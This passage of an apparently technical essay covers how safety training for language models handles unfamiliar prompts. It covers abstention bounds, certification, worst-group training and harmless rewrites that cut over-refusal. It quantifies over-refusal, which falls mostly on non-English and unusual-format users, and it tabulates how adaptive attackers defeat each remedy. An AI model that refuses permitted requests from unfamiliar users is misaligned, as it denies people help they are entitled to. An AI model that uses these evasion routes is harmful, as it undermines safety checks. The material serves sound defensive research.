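$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

where $v$ is again the VC dimension of the rules. Take $n$ to be 110,295, the number of safety prompts in Olmo 3's Instruct data. With $v=10$ and 95% confidence, the learner abstains on at most 9.5% of prompts like the safety data and errs on at most 19% of deployment prompts. With $v=1{,}601$, both limits exceed 100%. A developer can trade one rate for the other, but halving the permitted error roughly doubles the bound on abstentions. Imperfect rules are also expensive. If the best rule errs on 1% of prompts in both distributions, no learner can guarantee rates much below 10%, ignoring constants.

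The batch of unlabelled deployment prompts is essential. If $f$ errs on a single odd prompt, an attacker can send that prompt a thousand times. The copies look suspicious only as a batch, because some rule that fits the safety data disagrees with $f$ on all of them.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that training a classifier to recognize deployment prompts and abstaining on whatever it picks out can fail with simple classifiers, even when the safety data contain no information about the new prompts. Their method first separates the prompts that $f$ would refuse from those it would answer, then looks for recognizable deployment prompts within each group. They also prove that learning with abstention is exactly as hard as learning a rule that must avoid one type of error almost entirely.

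Computation is a serious obstacle even for simple rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives much faster algorithms for rules such as linear boundaries and decision trees. These algorithms remove regions in which nearly all the points are outliers, but they assume that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a normal one. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that efficient learners need an assumption of this kind, whether they reject single inputs or whole test sets. Safety data come from filters, templates and human writers, so we can't expect the data to satisfy such an assumption.

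### Who bears the cost of refusing the unfamiliar

A model can refuse a prompt because the user wants something harmful, or abstain because the safety data contain few similar prompts. Users may see the same message in both cases, but a model that abstains rejects harmless prompts along with harmful ones of the same kind.

Suppose 100,000 deployment prompts have the same mix as the worked example, and 1% of each kind are harmful. Suppose also that the system abstains on 1% of plain English prompts, 20% of prompts in other languages and 90% of prompts in unusual formats.

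| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Abstentions | Harmful among them | Harmless among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 60,000 | 600 | 6 | 594 |
| Other languages | 30,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 |
| Unusual formats | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| All prompts | 100,000 | 15,600 | 156 | 15,444 |

On the safety data, the same system abstains only 3% of the time, so its $A_P$ looks excellent. In deployment, it refuses 99 harmless prompts for every harmful one it refuses. People who write in other languages or unusual formats send 40% of the prompts but receive 96% of the unnecessary refusals. Even if the model would otherwise have answered every harmful prompt, this policy makes sense only when a harmful answer is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. That may be true of help with a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely for most requests that a safety policy covers.

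Abstaining does less damage if it means something milder than refusing, such as asking the user to rephrase or sending the prompt to a slower, more careful check. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns each abstention a fixed penalty, and its bound on the total loss grows by that penalty times the statistical distance between training and test data. If the penalty for a request to rephrase is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the 30-point shift in the worked example adds at most 3 points to the total loss.

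Many systems abstain when the model's confidence is low, which can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all examples raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, abstaining more often lowered accuracy in the worst group, because the model was most confident where it was wrong. A system that refuses only when its confidence is low would likewise keep answering prompts in a format where it is confidently wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves advise against abstention when it would fall mainly on a group that the training data neglected, and recommend collecting more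 diverse data instead.

### Certifying accuracy and coverage together

A system that abstains on every prompt makes no errors, so a useful guarantee must also set a minimum share of prompts that the system answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, ask when a developer can certify both that at most a share $r$ of the returned answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share $c$ of deployment prompts. Their procedure issues no certificate if the data cannot support both claims.

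Let $c^*$ be the largest share the system could answer while meeting the error limit, and let $s=c^*-c$ be the margin. Let $\kappa$ measure how far the error rate on the riskiest prompts within $c^*$ exceeds $r$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, certification takes about

$$\frac{c}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{labelled source prompts and}\ \frac{c}{s^2}\ \text{unlabelled deployment prompts.}$$

Only the error claim needs labels, because a developer can see whether the system answered without knowing whether it should have. With $c=60\%$, $s=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the developer needs about 24,000 labelled and 240 unlabelled prompts. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

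These figures assume that the developer knows the density ratios. If the developer knows only an upper limit on them, no amount of data can certify some systems that comfortably meet both requirements. Liu and colleagues therefore divide inputs into kinds in advance and assume that the ratio is constant within each kind, as in the worked example. In a simulated audit of 1,024 settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 when given the ratios and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those certificates was wrong. On a real shift, from questions about one collection of text to questions about news articles, the procedure issued no certificates.

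The procedure also requires a finite density ratio, so it cannot certify anything about a kind of prompt that is absent from the safety data. It is better suited to a language with a few hundred safety examples than to one with none.

### When ten new examples outweigh thousands of old ones

Ben-David and colleagues, who proved the divergence bound, also worked out how to combine a few labelled target examples with many source examples. Let there be $m_T$ target and $m_S$ source examples. The learner minimizes $\theta$ times the error on the target examples plus $1-\theta$ times the error on the source examples. Without constants and logarithms, its excess error on the target is at most about

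$$\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{\frac{\theta^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{m_S}}\;+\;(1-\theta)\,A,$$

where $A$ is half the divergence plus the joint error $\lambda$ and an allowance for sampling. The first part is noise, which more data of either type can reduce. The second part is the penalty for learning from the wrong distribution, and extra source data do nothing to reduce it.

Once $m_T$ reaches $v/A^2$, the best choice is $\theta=1$, which ignores the source data no matter how much there is. With $v=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, which are close to the values in the experiments on product reviews, that threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Adding ten target examples to 10,000 source examples would change little. The formula gives the ten a combined weight of 0.28%, so each counts about as much as three source examples.

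Ten examples can be enough when little remains to be learned. The model described earlier gives harmful Swahili prompts a harm score of 0.6, and English data cannot show whether the cut-off should be 0.5 or 0.7. One harmful Swahili prompt labelled "refuse" rules out 0.7. If half of all Swahili prompts are harmful, a random sample of ten has only about a 0.1% chance of containing no harmful prompt. Ten is also above the formula's threshold, which is four target examples because a cut-off has a VC dimension of 1 and $A$ is 0.5.

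For a large model free to change all its parameters, $v$ is so high that the formula would never favour ten examples. In practice, training may be closer to choosing a cut-off, because the model has already learned most of the relevant features in pretraining. When Shimabucoro and colleagues added languages to instruction tuning, nearly all the gain came from the first 400 examples in each language. But that experiment did not test refusals, and even if ten examples are enough to teach a rule, they are too few to check it.

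Old data in several languages can also be worth reweighting. Ben-David and colleagues extend the bound to mixtures of sources, which may lie closer to the target than any single source. Safety data in Russian and Turkish together might resemble Bashkir prompts more closely than either does alone.

### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization limits a model's worst average error over a set of possible target distributions. Unlike importance weighting, it needs no forecast of the deployment mix. Its most common form minimizes the highest error rate among named groups, one of the earlier defences against attackers.

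*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) reports that the simple form of this method fails with large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, so the training loss is near zero in all groups, no group stands out as the worst, and errors appear only on new examples. Combining the method with a stronger penalty on large weights or with early stopping, both of which limit how closely the network fits the data, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The same difficulty would arise with the ten unusual-format prompts in the worked example, because a language model could memorize them.

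The developer can avoid naming groups by guarding against every target within some distance of the source. For a target $Q$,

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)\,\operatorname{Var}_P(e)},$$

where $e$ is the error rate of the smallest unit whose frequency can change. In the worked example, the chi-squared divergence is 10.3. If only the mix of the three kinds can change, the highest average error at that distance is 12.5%, not far above the actual 10.2%. If the frequency of each individual prompt can change, it is 56%. A developer who names no groups therefore has to prepare for much worse cases, most of which ordinary use would never produce.

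In their survey of distribution shift and safety, Liu and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers train a simple model first, then train a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. This finds hard examples without group labels, but only among examples the developer already has. Named groups also help when models can abstain. After Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on the worst-performing group, letting them abstain improved accuracy in every group.

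### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The safety data also need to cover harmless prompts, particularly those that share words or subjects with harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless parts of a harmful training prompt "refusal triggers". They had GPT-4o make each harmful prompt harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to retrieve documents from one legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and fine-tuned it to refuse the original prompts.

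Before fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused every rewrite. When harmless examples received 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of the rewrites, but only 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details.

Xue and colleagues then compared two sources of harmless training data: about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 248 rewrites of the harmful prompts. The table shows refusals on JailbreakBench, which has matching sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The harm gaps are calculated from the published rates.

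| Model and training method | Harmless data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | – | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 248 rewrites | 97% | 56% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 248 rewrites | 95% | 18% | 0.77 |
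| Qwen2.5, before training | – | 22% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 248 rewrites | 99% | 75% | 0.24 |

Fine-tuning with Alpaca taught both models to refuse every harmful prompt but left them worse at telling the two sets apart than before. This is probably because Alpaca prompts look nothing like the harmful ones, so the rule "refuse anything that mentions breaking, stealing or office documents" fits the training data as well as the real policy does. The rewrites contradict that rule and fill a coverage gap on the harmless side of the boundary, and 248 of them helped more than 22,000 examples from elsewhere did.

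However, Llama complied with more harmful prompts when trained with the rewrites than with Alpaca. On SorryBench, its compliance rate after fine-tuning was 8.0% with the rewrites and 1.4% with Alpaca. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 25.3% and 8.2%. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals of harmless prompts below the level before training, but in their own fine-tuning results, Llama refused 5% of ordinary dialogue prompts before training and 21% afterwards.

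Similarity alone doesn't explain every result. Llama refused 96% of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning with Alpaca, but only 1% after fine-tuning with the rewrites. Yet rewritten requests about burglary and fraud are hardly more similar to arithmetic than general instructions are. The two training sets also differ greatly in size, which could affect the results. A better-controlled comparison used looser paraphrases of the rewrites as training data. Refusals of ordinary dialogue prompts then rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while compliance on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. All these rates come from searching responses for typical refusal phrases, which doesn't catch unhelpful answers without those phrases.

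The rewrites are easy to produce because they require only harmful prompts that the developer already has. But Xue and colleagues kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it, so the data excludes any harmless request that GPT-4o wrongly refuses. Training data in a new language also needs harmless examples. If all ten new Swahili examples are harmful, a model can fit them perfectly by refusing everything in Swahili.

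### Attackers who respond to each remedy

Each way of adding data or certifying a system relies on something that an adaptive attacker can change.

| Remedy | Assumption | How an attacker breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified error and coverage | Within each kind of prompt, deployment prompts resemble the safety data | By sending only the failing prompts of that kind. Liu and colleagues simulated this, and the system broke its certified limits with no sign in the certificate. |
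| Labelled target data | The new examples come from the distribution that the model will face | By moving to another language or format |
| Training for the worst group | The developer has named every group that matters | By finding an unnamed format, or the weakest prompts in a named group |
| Matched harmless data | Harmless wording goes with a harmless purpose | By copying the wording, for example by claiming to have legal access to the cabinet |

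Learning with abstention is more robust. One version of the guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues, for fixed batches of prompts, holds even if the attacker knows the safety data, the trained rule and the algorithm, because the learner chooses where to abstain after the attacker has submitted the prompts. This batch assumption fails in a chat service, where the chatbot has to respond to each prompt immediately and the attacker can then adjust the next one.

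*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this case. Prompts arrive one at a time. Ordinary prompts come from a fixed distribution and the rest come from an attacker, and the learner doesn't know which are which. Mistakes count against the learner on any prompt, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner who knows the ordinary distribution exactly can keep both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions low, even against an adaptive attacker. For a million prompts and a class of rules with VC dimension 10, it makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two unnecessary abstentions.

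Without that knowledge, the numbers rise to roughly 3,200 of each, ignoring constants. The general guarantee also covers only attackers who fix their prompts in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. An attacker can send several runs of prompts that each look like ordinary use, so the learner can't tell which run is genuine and must risk either mistakes or unnecessary abstentions.

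Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee against adaptive attackers for linear rules, among others, but it includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of features. With 1,600 features, that term is about $10^{16}$, so the guarantee is useless for any realistic number of prompts. All these results also assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every prompt, or at least after every prompt it doesn't abstain on, but a chatbot usually isn't corrected after it explains something dangerous.
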